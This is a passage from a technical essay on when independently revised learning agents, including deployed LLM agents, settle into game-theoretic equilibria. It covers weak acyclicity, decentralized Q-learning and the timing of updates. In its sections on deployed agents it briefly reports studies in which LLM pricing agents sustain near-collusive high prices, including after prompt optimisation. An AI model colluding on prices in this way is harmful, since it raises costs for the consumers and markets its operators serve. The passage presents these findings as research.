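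| Rounds per phase | Phases spent in equilibrium | Phases with the same profile as under exact best replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

A hundred rounds per phase were enough to keep the agents in equilibrium most of the time. But even with 1,000 rounds, their profile differed from the one under exact best replies in 31 per cent of phases. Both processes were almost always in equilibrium at that length, so most of these differences must be cases in which one reached cooperation and the other mutual defection. Estimation errors too small to prevent settling can therefore still determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The theorem doesn't give the probability of each equilibrium, but with very long phases these probabilities approach those under exact best replies with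 inertia.

### More ways out of a loop

Arslan and Yüksel give a second version of the method for loops that agents can leave only through a smaller improvement. In each phase, each agent picks one alternative policy at random and estimates its value alongside that of the baseline. If the alternative appears at least as good in every state and better in at least one, the agent switches to it at the end of the phase, again with some inertia. With this version, agents reach equilibrium in every game that is weakly acyclic for better replies. But an agent with 1,024 policies may need many phases to find an improvement.

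Simultaneous revision caused loops in earlier sections, but it can also help agents reach an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel construct a three-agent game with six profiles from which no one-at-a-time path of better replies leads to an equilibrium. At one of these profiles, agents 2 and 3 would each gain by changing. If they change together, agent 1 then gains by changing, which brings all three to an equilibrium. Both versions of the learning method allow such joint moves, so the convergence theorems also hold for games in which agents can reach an equilibrium only by sometimes moving together.

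### What the guarantee costs

The convergence theorem doesn't say how long the phases must be or how many the agents need. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, provide explicit bounds for both. They begin with the number of phases. If agent $j$ has inertia $\lambda_j$ and $|\Pi_j|$ policies, the chance that exact best replies reach an equilibrium within $L$ phases is at least

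$$\hat p = \left(\min_j \frac{1-\lambda_j}{|\Pi_j|}\prod_{i \ne j}\lambda_i\right)^{L}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the chance that, in each of $L$ phases, the right agent switches to the right policy while all the others keep theirs. For the format ring with an inertia of one half, $\hat p$ is 1/16, and the bound guarantees a 99 per cent chance that the agents have settled after 73 phases. The exact calculation gives 17 phases, so the bound is conservative even for a tiny game.

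The bound worsens quickly as the number of agents grows. With 20 agents and an inertia of 50 per cent, the chance that one particular agent moves while the other 19 hold still is about 1 in a million. Raising the inertia to 95 per cent improves this to 1 in 53. The best inertia depends on the number of agents, so an agent that doesn't know about the others can't set its inertia accordingly. Play may reach equilibrium much faster than the bound implies, because satisfied agents stay put anyway and several paths may lead there.

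Gao and colleagues then bound the length of a phase, which must grow in inverse proportion to how often the rarest combination of state and action occurs. Agents must explore to observe these rare combinations. If an agent in the format ring explores in 10 per cent of rounds and then picks a format at random, it tries the format it isn't using in only 5 per cent of rounds. In a phase of 50 rounds, it has an 8 per cent chance of never trying that format.

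More exploration gives an agent more data, but it also distorts what the other agents learn. If each of 20 agents explores in 1 per cent of rounds, each agent faces at least one exploring agent in 17 per cent of rounds, so it learns to reply to a mixture of the others' policies and their random actions. To limit this effect, Gao and colleagues reduce the exploration rate roughly in inverse proportion to the number of other agents. Agents then try rarely used actions even less often, so phases have to lengthen roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

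The length of the phase also depends on the payoffs, because an agent must be able to distinguish two actions whenever their values differ, even slightly. If the smallest such difference is halved, the agent needs about four times as many observations of each action. It must also explore about half as often, so the phase has to be about eight times as long. The bound grows even faster with patience. Its main term grows with $1/(1-\beta)^5$, so raising the discount factor $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 100,000.

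These phase lengths are sufficient, and agents in the prisoner's dilemma can do well with far shorter ones. But an operator can't easily tell how short the phases can safely be. The right tolerance and exploration rate depend on the smallest difference in value for any agent, and the agents can't compute that difference from their own payoffs alone.

### Staying when satisfied, trying anything when not

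The satisficing paths from the section on weak acyclicity offer a way to cover more games. On these paths, only dissatisfied agents change policy, but they may try any policy. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* calls a game generalized weakly acyclic if such a path leads from every profile to an equilibrium. These are exactly the games in which agents settle with probability 1 from any starting profile when each dissatisfied agent repeatedly picks a policy at random.

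The relaxation helps because a dissatisfied agent can make others dissatisfied too, which frees them to move. If nobody is satisfied, all agents may change at once, so they can reach any profile in one step, including an equilibrium. This also explains why one strict equilibrium is enough with two agents. If only one is dissatisfied, it can switch to its part of that equilibrium. The other agent is then either already playing its own part or dissatisfied, because in a strict equilibrium that part is its only best reply. If it is dissatisfied, it can switch too. The paper shows that the equilibrium needs to be strict for only one agent.

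In the game of the crawler and the website, better replies never lead from the loop to the licence. Suppose instead that in each round every dissatisfied agent picks one of its three policies at random. In the loop, only the losing agent is dissatisfied, and it proposes the licence with probability 1/3. When only one agent has proposed the licence, both are dissatisfied, so both pick again at random and choose the licence together with probability 1/9. Otherwise they return to the loop, or again only one of them proposes the licence. Starting from the loop, they take 24 rounds on average to reach the licence equilibrium.

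Ties can still block these paths. In one of the paper's examples, a satisfied agent would have to change its policy to reach the only equilibrium. The other agent can't give it a reason to change, because the first agent is indifferent among all its policies when the other plays its part of the equilibrium. With more than two agents, a strict equilibrium isn't enough by itself. It is enough if, whenever some but not all of the agents are fixed at their parts of it, the game among the rest has only one equilibrium. At least one agent that isn't yet playing its part is then always dissatisfied, so the agents can adopt their parts one after another. Symmetric games with an equilibrium also have such paths. But some games with an equilibrium remain out of reach, as Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 theorem implies for any uncoupled rule that uses only the current profile.

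Learning agents can follow these paths with one change to Arslan and Yüksel's method. At the end of a phase, an agent whose policy isn't among its estimated best replies sometimes switches to a policy chosen from all of its policies, not just the estimated best replies. The same three convergence guarantees then hold for every generalized weakly acyclic stochastic game. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* tests the modified method on a game with two agents, two states and three actions, which gives each agent nine policies. In this game, better replies can loop without an exit. The simulation ran for 300 phases of 30,000 rounds each, and the agents were in equilibrium more consistently in later phases.

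Random search becomes slow when agents have many policies. If two agents have 1,024 policies each and both must pick the right one at the same time, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. The agents may also receive very low payoffs while they search, which a firm may not accept if its product is already in use.

The paper cites a proof that, if agents can randomise, every finite game has a satisficing path from any profile to an equilibrium, which may be mixed. However, a random search wouldn't find that equilibrium, because the chance of picking exactly the right way to randomise from infinitely many is zero. Agents could instead aim for an approximate equilibrium and count as satisfied when they are close enough to a best reply. Researchers have proved that suitable paths exist for two agents and for symmetric games, but the general case is open.

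### Learning without common phases

All of these methods require the agents to start and end their phases together. If one agent revises in the middle of another's phase, the other's estimates mix observations from before and after the change. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel later analysed a version of decentralized Q-learning without common phases and gave conditions under which it still leads to equilibrium with high probability. The agents update their estimates with a constant step size, so the influence of old observations fades at a steady rate. With a shrinking step size, later observations would have less and less influence.

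Other researchers have dropped value estimates and let agents respond directly to their payoffs. In 2009, Jason Marden, Peyton Young and co-authors designed such rules for weakly acyclic games without a changing state. Each agent has a baseline action, occasionally tries others, and uses the payoffs it receives to decide whether to change its baseline. Noise makes this harder, because a high payoff may be due to luck. Chasparis (2025) writes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* that earlier methods of this type dealt with noise by having the agents synchronise their exploration, which again requires coordination.

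Chasparis avoids this by giving each agent a probability for every action and having it adjust these probabilities gradually. The agent usually draws its action from these probabilities, but with a small probability $\lambda$ it picks one uniformly at random. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just used. The increase is proportional to the payoff if the payoff reaches the agent's aspiration level, a slowly moving average of its past payoffs. Otherwise, the increase is smaller and can be close to zero.

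He proves that in a weakly acyclic game, the agents spend almost all their time in equilibrium in the long run if the step size and the noise are small enough and random choices are rare enough. All payoffs must be positive, the noise must be bounded, and an agent that moves the group from an equilibrium to a profile that isn't one must always lower its own payoff. The agents settle less fully than in Arslan and Yüksel's strongest result, because they keep making occasional random choices.

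Chasparis tested the method on a stag hunt, a coordination game with one equilibrium that pays more and another that is safer. Two agents get 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose B gets 3 and the other gets 1. With an older rule that has no aspiration level, the agents rarely played A together, with or without noise. With the new rule, the share of rounds in which both chose A approached 100 per cent as the runs got longer. He ran ten simulations for each length, with a step size of 0.06.

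The payoffs from failed experiments explain the difference. Under the older rule, an agent that tries B while the other plays A gets 3 and moves 18 per cent of the way towards always playing B. An agent that tries A while the other plays B gets only 1 and moves 6 per cent of the way towards always playing A. The agents therefore leave the good equilibrium more easily than the safe one. Under the new rule, both payoffs are well below the aspiration level, and either experiment moves the agent only 0.24 per cent of the way.

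The same arithmetic shows why the method can be slow. Suppose that the agents play different actions and the one playing B tries A, which pays it 5. With a step size of $\epsilon$ and a payoff of $u$, the probability of A after $t$ uses in a row is $1-(1-\epsilon u)^t$, if it started near zero. The chance that the agent never goes back is therefore about

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left[1-(1-\epsilon u)^t\right].$$

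For $\epsilon = 0.06$ and $u = 5$, this is about 4 per cent. Halving the step size lowers it to about 0.025 per cent. The proof requires small steps, but they make even a clear improvement unlikely to last. Chasparis acknowledges that the resulting delay could be too long for engineering systems and suggests starting with larger steps and reducing them later.

He also gives a rule for predicting which equilibrium the agents will favour. For every profile that isn't an equilibrium, we select an improving move so that the selected moves lead to equilibria. Each move has a weight of 1 divided by the mover's new payoff, and the agents favour the equilibria reached by the selection with the lowest total weight. To apply this to the format ring, we add 2 to all payoffs so that they are positive. Adopting t then gives the mover a payoff of 3 and has a weight of 1/3, while dropping it gives a payoff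 of 2 and has a weight of 1/2. In the selection with the lowest total weight, an agent adopts t at each of the six mixed profiles, which leads to ttt. In the long run, the agents would therefore favour the equilibrium that all three prefer, wherever they started.

The rule assumes that a single losing move is enough to leave an equilibrium and start towards another, as it is in the ring. Its prediction could be wrong in a game where several agents would have to make losing moves together.

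### Small steps up a potential

Independent policy gradient is another way to learn without phases. Each agent picks its actions at random according to a set of probabilities, estimates how small changes in those probabilities would affect its total payoff, and adjusts them slightly in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. All agents do this at the same time.

Agents that each adjust their policy in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest can approach equilibrium in Markov potential games, which extend exact potential games to settings with a shared state. In these games, a single function of all agents' policies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected total payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy, from any starting state. Among changes to an agent's own probabilities, the direction that raises its payoff fastest therefore also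 raises the potential fastest. If the steps are small enough, the potential rises even when all agents update simultaneously. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents approach an equilibrium in this way. Games in which all agents have identical payoffs belong to this class. But a game can fall outside it even if the payoffs in every state form a potential game, because actions also affect which state comes next.

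Policy gradient needs neither inertia nor common phases, but it relies on the game having a potential, which is a much stronger assumption than weak acyclicity. Without a potential, the outcome varies from game to game. In the crawler's game, the two agents keep cycling through routes and guards if neither ever proposes the licence. The format ring has no potential either, but its agents settle if they update in small steps.

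To see this, let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ uses t. Its expected payoff is $p_i(2p_{i-1}-1)$, where $p_{i-1}$ belongs to its predecessor. It therefore raises $p_i$ if its predecessor uses t more than half the time and lowers it otherwise. Start at t00 and let the agents adjust continuously at a rate of $2p_{i-1}-1$. Agent 3's probability stays at 0, so agent 1's falls steadily as $p_1 = 1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time elapsed. Agent 2's follows

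$$p_2 = \tau - \tau^2,$$

which never exceeds 1/4. Agent 3 therefore never has a reason to adopt t, and at $\tau = 1$ all three use the default format. From tt0, the same calculation leads to ttt. When the agents make full best replies at the same time, by contrast, both starting points lead to endless rotation. The gradual version settles because agent 1 has begun to abandon t before agent 2 has fully adopted it.

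## Whether deployed AI agents meet the conditions

The most useful guarantee for independent teams concerns weakly acyclic games. Agents that give better replies in such a game reach equilibrium with probability 1 if they revise one at a time in random order, or if each independently skips some of its chances to revise, as long as every available improvement has some chance of coming next. To conclude from this that a shared deployment of AI agents will settle, one needs five premises:

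1. Each agent has a finite number of possible policies.
2. Payoffs stay fixed while the agents revise.
3. Every revision is a better reply, or a best reply where the guarantee needs one.
4. Revisions happen one at a time in random order, or agents skip them independently.
5. The game is weakly acyclic for the kind of reply the agents give.

If one of these fails, the agents may still settle, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

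### A finite list of policies

The first premise is literally true. A model's weights take up a finite number of bits and every model has a maximum prompt length, so the possible weights and prompts are finite in number. The obvious objection is that there are so many possibilities that a guarantee that agents will eventually find the right one is of little use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

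In practice, a team compares a handful of candidate prompts. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) analyses games in which each player picks a prompt and a fixed model turns it into probabilities over actions. Zhu proves that an equilibrium exists if the lists of prompts are finite and players may choose among them at random, but there may be no equilibrium in which each player keeps to one prompt. Agents can also settle on prompts even when some agents would gain by behaving differently, because their lists may not include a prompt that produces the better behaviour.

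A short list of policies can also leave out the one that would end a loop. In Apt and Simon's three-by-three game, agents that always choose their best reply go around in a loop, but agent 2 can end it by switching to policy Z, which brings a smaller gain than its best reply. If agent 2's team never considers Z, the game has no equilibrium.

### Payoffs that keep changing

The payoffs of deployed agents depend on their tasks, their users and the other agents present, all of which change. Even one new agent can unsettle a group. Suppose the format ring has settled at ttt and a fourth agent, using the default format, joins between agents 3 and 1. The newcomer receives t from agent 3, so it gains by adopting t. Agent 1 now receives the default format from the newcomer, so it gains by dropping t. If the newcomer moves first, everyone agrees again, but if agent 1 moves first, the formats can start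 circulating again. An operator could prevent this by having newcomers adapt before anyone else revises.

Entrants do less harm in some other games. When agents share servers and each uses one at a time, Milchtaich's proof implies that an entrant sets off a single chain of best replies, and that each agent moves at most once if they move in a suitable order. Ten settled agents and an entrant can therefore settle again in at most eleven moves.

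Groups of AI agents can also fail to adjust their actions when conditions change, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports. Agents that have stopped changing their actions may therefore have missed a better reply rather than reached an equilibrium.

How much changing payoffs matter depends on how fast the agents settle. Suppose an unsettled group settles at each step with probability $r$, and something disturbs a settled group with probability $q$. In the long run, the group is settled for a share

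$$\frac{r}{r+q}$$

of the time. In the format ring, $r$ is 1/4 if each willing agent revises half the time. With one disturbance per hundred steps, the ring is settled 96 per cent of the time. Ten agents with two policies each and unrelated payoffs need about 1,000 turns to settle, so with the same rate of disturbance they would be settled only 9 per cent of the time.

The theorem can still apply in a live market where payoffs keep changing, because small changes leave the improvement graph as it was unless some agent is nearly indifferent between two policies. In the format ring, every switch changes the mover's payoff by exactly 1, so the graph stays the same as long as every payoff shifts by less than 1/2.

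Learning agents in a market can also keep changing their actions when payoffs don't change. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys research on algorithms that set prices, place bids and order stock. In fixed games, such algorithms can converge, cycle or behave chaotically, and the survey cites an argument that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. Convergence results exist for potential games and for games with strategic complements, in which a higher action by one agent makes a higher action more worthwhile for the others. An operator therefore can't conclude from fluctuating prices that demand is fluctuating. Running the same agents in a simulation with constant demand would help to tell whether the fluctuations come from demand or from the agents' learning.

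### Choosing an action and revising a policy

Most experiments with language-model agents have them choose an action in every round, such as a price or a route, while the model's weights and instructions stay the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes an action from a strategy, which in a repeated game is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An agent can change its action in every round while following the same strategy, but a team that rewrites the agent's prompt replaces the strategy.

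Agents can therefore settle on policies while their actions keep changing. In one of Kang's games, two firms take turns running a promotion, and each punishes a departure from this pattern with two rounds of price war. If neither firm could gain by changing its policy, their policies are in equilibrium even though their prices change every round.

An action that looks like a mistake in one round can likewise be part of a best reply over many. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* includes a game in which two agents bid for shares of a resource. Each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, both bid 0.5 in the one-round equilibrium and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. Bidding 0.1 looks like a mistake in a single round, because an agent could earn about 1.21 by raising its bid to 0.35. Now suppose the other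 agent matches low bids but switches to 0.5 for good after a high one. Over ten rounds, bidding 0.1 throughout earns 9, while raising the bid in the first round earns at most about 5.7.

Experiments on actions are thus only indirect evidence about how agents revise their policies. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence, since it rewrites pricing agents' instructions over three rounds of optimisation. The optimised agents behave more stably than the original ones and sustain high prices more reliably. The paper reports profit and distance from the monopoly profit, which don't show whether one seller could gain by changing its prompt while the others kept theirs.

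*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) takes six pricing strategies generated by GPT-5-mini, estimates how well they do against one another, and treats the choice of strategy as a game. Two of the strategies are pure equilibria, and both earn profits close to those of perfect collusion. Sellers that revise their strategies by better replies could therefore settle at high prices, at least if they consider only these six.

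### Do language models give better replies?

Several experiments compare language models' actions with an equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had models run firms in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and total production determines the price. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, studied agents that repeatedly choose routes. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had agents decide each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word.

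| Experiment | Model | Agents | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and Jacobson, two firms | GPT-4 | 2 | 300 periods, 9 runs | Average prices from 10% to over 80% above equilibrium |
| Deshpande and Jacobson, five firms | GPT-4 | 5 | 300 periods, 3 runs | Average prices 12% to 32% above equilibrium |
| *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, bidding | Gemini Pro | 2 | 10 rounds in the cooperative runs | Equilibrium or cooperation, depending on the prompt |
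| Goodyear and colleagues | GPT-4o | 18 | 40 rounds | Near equilibrium or far from it, depending on how agents see the past |
| Mori and Johnson | Gemini, GPT and Claude models | 3 or 4 | 30 to 100 rounds, 43 runs | Often more overload than with random requests |
| *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* | Several | 24 | Varies | Models that reach agreement do so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game |

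In the Cournot market, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always produced its equilibrium quantity and all three against a firm that always gave best replies. Against another copy of itself, it sometimes produced only half the equilibrium quantity, which kept prices high. Deshpande and Jacobson calculated that from every situation the copies reached, best replies would have brought production within 1 per cent of equilibrium in three steps on average. So the copies weren't giving best replies to each other's current production.

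The paper calls this tacit collusion. GPT-4 may instead have failed to find its best reply, because another learning model is harder to learn from than a firm with a simple rule. As evidence for collusion, the paper notes that the models stayed close to the best level of investment, their other decision. But full investment was the best choice whatever the rival did, so it was easier to find. Under either explanation, the two firms did not approach the one-round equilibrium.

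Instructions can strongly affect whether agents play best replies. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round played best replies and converged to equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over several rounds changed their actions very slowly. When the prompt didn't specify a horizon, agents seemed to alternate between short-term and long-term play, and the outcome was unstable. An operator can therefore help make the better-reply premise true through the prompt, although the paper notes that the results depend on the model.

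The routing experiment helps to distinguish poor replies from reasonable replies made at the same time. In the first of its two networks, 18 agents choose between two identical routes, and the only equilibria split them nine to nine. In one of the paper's sample histories, 13 agents take one route, then 17 take the other, then 14 take the first. At 13 to 5, each agent on the crowded route would save 70 points, a fifth of its cost, if it alone switched. Switching is therefore reasonable for each of them, but too many switch at once.

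When agents received a full transcript of earlier rounds, only about 15 per cent of them took the emptier route on average. Goodyear and colleagues observed that these agents often considered only the latest round. When agents received a summary instead, the emptier route carried about 40 per cent. If eighteen agents each chose a route by tossing a coin, the average would be 41 per cent, so the summaries removed the crowding but didn't clearly produce coordination beyond chance.

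The second network has a third route that is at least as good as the others whatever the other agents do, so timing can't explain why an agent avoids it. On average, fewer than 5 of the 18 agents chose this route when they saw full transcripts, raw payoffs and everybody's choices. The average rose to 17.7 when each agent saw a summary of its own choices and how much it had lost by not taking the best route. Human participants in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. The same model can therefore satisfy or violate the premise, depending on how its operator presents earlier rounds.

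Mori and Johnson's results are harder to interpret. With four agents and room for two requests, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for agents that request at random half the time. Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models. Frequent overload also doesn't show that the agents failed to settle, because overload can be an equilibrium in this game. An agent earns 1 for requesting when the requests fit the capacity or for abstaining when they don't, and loses 1 otherwise. If three of the four request, each of the three loses 1, but an agent that withdrew would still lose 1 because the remaining two requests would fit. The fourth agent earns 1 by abstaining and would lose 1 by requesting, so no agent gains by switching.

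Agents playing the naming game sometimes abandon a word when keeping it would be the better reply. This happens even though the game rewards both members of a pair for choosing the same word, which should help them settle. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* describes a run in which all 24 agents used one word until six committed themselves to another. If every pair is equally likely to meet, keeping the old word was the better reply for the other 18, because each would match 74 per cent of its partners by keeping it and 26 per cent by switching. But the new word had completely replaced the old one after 162 interactions.

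A group of agents can also settle without agreeing. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 agents choose among ten letters on networks where each agent has three neighbours. A group that splits into clusters can still be in equilibrium, because an agent with two neighbours using M and one using P does best by using M. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) counts a population as converged once more than 98 per cent of recent interactions succeed. With some pairs of words, populations never reach that level within the limit of 100,000 rounds. A population in stable clusters and one that keeps changing can both count as not converged by this measure.

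Researchers also disagree about what the naming experiments show. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the original results can't be distinguished from the effects of the models' training data, which may have included the naming game itself. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study populations of models in a well-established setting, and that the groups developed biases that individual agents lacked. Operators need to know whether agents would coordinate equally well on an unfamiliar task, and success in a familiar game is weak evidence that they would.

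Teams that revise whole policies can enforce the better-reply premise by testing each candidate against the current versions of the other agents and deploying it only if it earns more than the current policy. The test must last long enough for the other agents to react under their existing rules. Otherwise, a policy of undercutting could pass and then lose money once its rivals respond. A long enough test measures what the whole policy earns, so it doesn't matter whether the model cooperates or competes in any single round.

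### Agents that learn to predict one another

In Kang's proof, agents reach equilibrium differently, by forecasting one another instead of replying to current behaviour. Each agent starts with a list of strategies that the others might follow and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more play. To act, it draws one strategy from the list according to the current probabilities and chooses the plan that would do best against that strategy for the rest of the game. Kang thinks this describes language models, which sample their answers, better than the assumption that agents always maximise their expected payoff.

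Sampling costs an agent little once it is nearly certain. If the strategies on the list have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected payoff, by its own beliefs, is within

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

of the best possible. With probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, it is at most 0.02. As the agents learn, their forecasts become accurate and their plans become nearly optimal. Kang proves that from some point on, play is almost certain to stay close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

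The proof requires every agent to see all actions. Each agent's list of strategies the others might be using must be finite and include the ones they actually use. Play must eventually reveal which strategies are in use, or narrow the list to strategies that call for the same response. The proof does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors. The main version assumes that agents know their payoffs, and an extension lets them learn their payoffs from noisy private observations. The theorem sets no limit on how long agents take to learn or to reach equilibrium.

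The theorem's most restrictive assumption for deployed agents is that each one keeps the rule it started with. Kang points out that an agent's beliefs and actions may still change as it learns, because the rule determines how it learns. But if a team rewrites the prompt or a provider replaces the model, the other agents' evidence is about a rule no longer in use. The theorem therefore supports the view that agents can settle between revisions of their rules, but it doesn't show that the revisions will stop.

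Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs per game and at least 200 rounds per run. When a simple prompt told each agent to predict the other's next move and then reply to it, the agents played equilibrium actions in rounds 190 to 200 of every game. In a harder test, the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern for the agents to follow. Agents using the simple method never did so, while those using Kang's sampling procedure followed the pattern in at least 99.5 per cent of rounds 190 to 200. When payoffs were unknown and noisy, this fell to between 73 and 79 per cent. The procedure gave the model a list of strategies and used simulated play to choose a reply, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary deployed agent would do the same.

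### Shared base models and revisions that coincide

Independent teams may revise together because their agents depend on the same provider. When Cursor releases a new version of its coding model, it changes the policy of every agent that runs on that version. Operators that accept a provider's current version all change when it does. Providers can also offer dated releases, such as the 6 August 2024 release of GPT-4o that Goodyear and colleagues used, and operators that select one can move to a newer release at different times. A provider's update may also lower a particular operator's payoff, in which case it isn't a better reply for that operator.

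The format ring shows why common timing matters. Suppose that at each step either all willing agents revise together, with probability $p$, or they all skip. From any mixed profile, the pattern then either moves one place along the ring, as it does when all agents revise at every step, or stays where it is. Inertia therefore only slows the rotation, which takes $3/p$ steps on average to return to its starting point.

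Real agents would rarely be so perfectly coordinated. Suppose instead that the agents follow a common draw in a share $c$ of the steps, and each makes its own draw in the rest. Only steps with separate draws can settle the ring, so the expected time is

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)\,p(1-p)}.$$

| Share of steps with a common draw | Expected steps to settle, if $p = 1/2$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 40 |
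| 99% | 400 |
| 100% | never |

Even a small amount of independence therefore preserves the guarantee, at a cost in time.

Agents built on the same base model may also choose the same replies. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that agents that predict in identical ways would either cycle or leave capacity unused when they compete for a limited resource. The 18 copies of GPT-4o behaved this way, crowding onto one route after another. They switched routes less when each saw only its own past choices, perhaps because their prompts then differed more.

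In Mori and Johnson's experiments, optimistic agents seem to have overloaded a shared resource mainly because each requested it too often. Mori and Johnson instead attribute overload to similar reasoning about a shared history. They gave the three agents in each group the same personality description and a resource that could serve only one of them. Optimists overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds, and cautious agents in 25 per cent. The paper's index of diversity runs from 1, for perfectly correlated choices, to 3, for uncorrelated ones. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 for all the groups with a shared description, which implies typical correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.14. Three independent agents that each request the resource 80 per cent of the time would also overload it in about 90 per cent of rounds. However, these runs used models from three companies, so they don't properly test agents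 with a common base.

Agents that share a model can still act differently if their circumstances differ. GPT-4 ran all five firms in Deshpande and Jacobson's market. The four largest produced less than their equilibrium quantities, while the smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and profited from the high price.

Using a variety of models as a remedy can backfire. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that model diversity and individual learning increase overload when a resource is scarce, but reduce it to almost zero when the resource is plentiful.

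Inertia requires only separate random draws, which agents can have even when they run on the same model. The draws should come from a random-number generator outside the model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents controlled only by prompts struggle with equilibria that require randomising. Mori and Johnson found that reversing an agent's final decision 15 per cent of the time kept its choices more random than the model's own sampling did.

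Updating at the same time can even help when agents do better by matching. If a provider switched all three agents in the format ring to t at once, they would be at ttt, and none would gain by switching away. The same update would do harm in the server example because it would send all three agents to the same server.

### Does the game have a way out?

Whether a deployment is weakly acyclic is probably the hardest premise to check, because the answer depends on every agent's payoffs. Some cases have a recognisable structure. When actions are numbers, such as quantities, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner give a test for a potential. For every two agents, a small increase in one agent's action must change the other's gain from a further increase by the same amount in both directions. The Cournot game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* passes. If agent $i$ produces $x_i$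 and values each unit at $b_i$, its payoff is

$$b_i x_i - x_i \sum_j x_j,$$

so an extra unit from any agent lowers every other agent's gain from producing more by exactly 1. A game without a potential can still be weakly acyclic, as the format ring is, so failing the test doesn't settle the matter.

An operator with access to all the agents can also measure the game's payoffs directly, as *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* does for two sellers. The operator lists the candidate policies, runs every combination in simulation and draws the improvement graph from the results. With six policies per agent, two agents have 36 combinations, three have 216 and ten have about 60 million. The method therefore suits small groups, or larger ones in which each agent interacts with only a few others.

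Measurement error can reverse an arrow when the gain is small. A cautious operator would count a move as an improvement only if the measured gain is clearly larger than the error, and count a profile as an equilibrium only if any agent that switched policy would clearly lose by it. If every profile has a path of clear improvements to a clear equilibrium, the measured game is weakly acyclic whichever way the doubtful arrows point. This result covers only the listed policies and the simulated conditions.

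Firms that don't share their agents can't measure the game this way, and they may not know one another's objectives. The results on random games give them only limited reassurance, because competitors' payoffs are not independent random draws.

It may be easier to design a system with a path to equilibrium than to find one in an existing system. The format ring is weakly acyclic because an agent can always return to a default format that works with anything. A platform can preserve such a default by supporting an old interface until all agents have agreed on a new one. The operator of a whole team can go further and score every agent on the joint result, which creates a potential function. But each agent's score then also depends on the others' work, so it is harder to tell which agent needs improvement. Separate firms are unlikely to accept a joint score.

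### Measures open to operators

If the game is weakly acyclic and the agents give suitable replies, the remaining task is to control the timing of revisions. The theory suggests four measures:

| Measure | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered updates | A shared calendar or a public log of deployments | Teams must wait or repeat tests, and a fixed cycle can still loop |
| Random order | A coordinator that draws one agent at a time | Long gaps between an agent's turns |
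| Independent skipping | A separate random draw for each agent, and a rate suited to the size of the group | Some known improvements go live late |
| Priority list | A coordinator, truthful reports of who can improve, and a game that settles under the list | Agents low on the list may wait a long time |

Staggering is more demanding than it looks. A revision is separate only if no other agent changes between the start of its test and its deployment. Suppose $n$ teams each deploy at random moments, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per week, and a test takes $w$ weeks. The chance that no other team deploys during a given test is

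$$e^{-(n-1)\lambda w}.$$

With three teams, weekly deployments and one-day tests, the chance that no other team deploys during a test is 75 per cent. With twenty teams it falls to 7 per cent, but shortening the tests to two hours raises it to 80 per cent. A public log would at least let a team see that another agent has changed and that the team should test again.

A random order avoids overlapping tests if each turn includes both the test and the deployment. With twenty agents and one-day turns, each agent would update every twenty days on average, which is too slow for urgent security fixes. The operator could exempt these fixes, because occasional exceptions in a weakly acyclic game delay settling but do not rule it out.

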